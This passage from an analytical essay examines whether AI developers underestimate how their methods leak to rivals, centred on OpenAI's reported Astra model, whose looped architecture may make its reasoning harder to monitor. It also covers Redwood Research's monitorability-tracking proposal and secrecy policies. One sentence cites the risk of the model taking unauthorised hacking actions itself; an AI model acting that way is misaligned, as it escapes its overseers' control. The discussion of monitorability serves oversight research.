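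The basic idea was already public. Academics have studied looped transformers since 2023 and have published working models, the largest with 20 billion weights. A competent rival could have started from those papers, so q in the formula was already high for the idea. It was lower for whatever OpenAI had learned about making the design work in a model of Astra's size. That knowledge isn't in the news reports.

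Competitors did learn that a leading company apparently considered the design worth using in its best model. When OpenAI released o1, similar news seems to have persuaded others to put staff and chips into reasoning models. The design could also attract competitors because it may save compute. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less compute, although savings in small models may not carry over to large ones.

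The news may also have weakened an informal rule. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. If a company had been avoiding such designs because everyone else was, it now has less reason to do so. The leakage formula doesn't include this effect, because a rival can copy a decision without obtaining any method.

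It is uncertain whether rivals will go much further than OpenAI. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written literature survey in which the number of repeats falls as models get larger, from an average of 32 in a model with 3.5 billion weights to four in a later one and two in the largest. If that pattern holds at Astra's scale, companies would gain little from many repeats and the feared race might not happen. The post's author had not read most of the surveyed papers, and nobody outside the leading companies has tested the design at that scale.

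OpenAI published a good deal about its decision to go ahead with Astra, but neither *Path to Astra* (2026) nor the launch summary discusses what would happen if competitors adopted the model's design. *Path to Astra* names two ways the model could cause severe harm through hacking: criminals could misuse it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. Because of these risks, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger runs until 28 August.

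Pachocki's reply shows that he was thinking about a race by 2 September, when the report was already public. OpenAI may have discussed the same danger months earlier without publishing anything, which is plausible given the concern among its researchers. A company worried that rivals would copy a design would have had good reason not to mention it before the launch.

The company had also publicly endorsed the general principle. In July 2025 Pachocki was one of about forty people who signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which recommends that developers consider how their decisions would affect people's ability to read a model's reasoning. According to TNW, some of Astra's critics had signed it too. The paper concerns the effect on a developer's own models, so a developer could follow its advice without considering what competitors would do.

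On 10 September 2026 Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*. The proposal asks each company to publish a policy on designs that hide reasoning, including how the company trades performance against the ability to monitor. It calls for the companies' reports to cover unreleased prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

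Rivals could learn from these disclosures which designs are promising. Redwood Research accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property, and suggests ways to limit how much. For instance, a company could state the depth of its model as a multiple of an open model's depth. An outside evaluator could then check the figure by interviewing staff, without seeing the design. If several companies published such figures, a developer could also see whether others were copying it, which it now has to guess.

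### Methods that developers have held back

Developers have often kept methods secret, sometimes partly to prevent copying. OpenAI's work on reasoning models is the clearest example. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that the first convincing results came in mid-2023, more than a year before the company released o1. He says OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers mainly to avoid pressure to train the model to make its reasoning look good, which would have made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Preventing distillation was a secondary reason.

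Anthropic has become stricter as it has grown. Until July 2026, its policy required it to share complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. The policy now requires sharing them with only 200 or more employees, because some of the information is sensitive enough to keep in a smaller group. At Dean's assumed rate, a group of 200 would probably still include someone who leaks, but the whole staff would be more likely to include one.

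Anthropic sometimes weighs leakage against other aims, at least when it decides who may read a document. It explicitly accepts some risk of a leak for the sake of oversight when its policy calls for a full outside review of a risk report. The company may then withhold passages from the reviewers only for legal reasons, not merely because they are sensitive or might leak. For the public version of METR's assessment, however, it removed evidence that might have helped competitors.

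All these measures restrict who learns about a method after the company has decided to develop it. They lower L by the same amount whether the company's motive is commercial or safety. The public record contains no case in which a leading developer decided not to develop or use a method because it might spread. OpenAI's delays to Astra don't count, since the company gave misuse and unauthorised actions as its reasons.

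Such a case would be hard to see from outside, because a company that rejected a powerful method because others might copy it would defeat its purpose by announcing that the method existed. Outsiders would therefore expect to find few public examples even if companies often made such decisions.

### Whether developers underestimate leakage

Showing that a company underestimated leakage requires both its estimate and a record of what happened. The leading developers haven't published numerical estimates for particular methods, so only a few rough comparisons are possible.

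When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, it said that other researchers had the technical ability to reproduce the model. A copy appeared that August, proving the company right. With o1, OpenAI overestimated how far its knowledge had spread, if the account that Buck Shlegeris heard is correct. OpenAI didn't underestimate the spread in either case, but two examples, one of them hearsay, don't establish a pattern.

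The argument that developers underestimate leakage is based mostly on how they make decisions. Different departments handle different routes, the frameworks focus on model weights, and the people who judge a method often want to use it. These are good reasons to expect low estimates. But a company could privately allow for all of these problems, and outsiders can't tell from the public record whether a company has done so or has never added up the routes.

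Some developers may also give leakage little weight because they think methods matter less than compute. Pachocki describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made while building larger models, and writes that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute". If so, any rival with enough chips will find most methods itself, so q is high and a leak changes little. This view fits the many refinements that several companies find at about the same time. It fits o1 less well, because other companies with plenty of chips had not released a reasoning model before OpenAI did, and DeepSeek soon built one with far less compute.

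Pachocki also thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful systems to defend themselves against other developers' AI. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. His argument would be stronger if he estimated how much OpenAI's own progress adds to the danger it wants to defend against.

A company could test how well it predicts leaks without revealing anything. Before it starts using a method, it could estimate the chance that an outsider will obtain the method within two years, and give the sealed estimate to an auditor. If it gave each of 20 methods a 10% chance, it should expect about two leaks. If the estimates were right and the leaks independent, five or more would happen only about 4% of the time, so five known leaks would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. Two known leaks would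 be weaker evidence that the estimates were right, because other methods might have leaked unnoticed.
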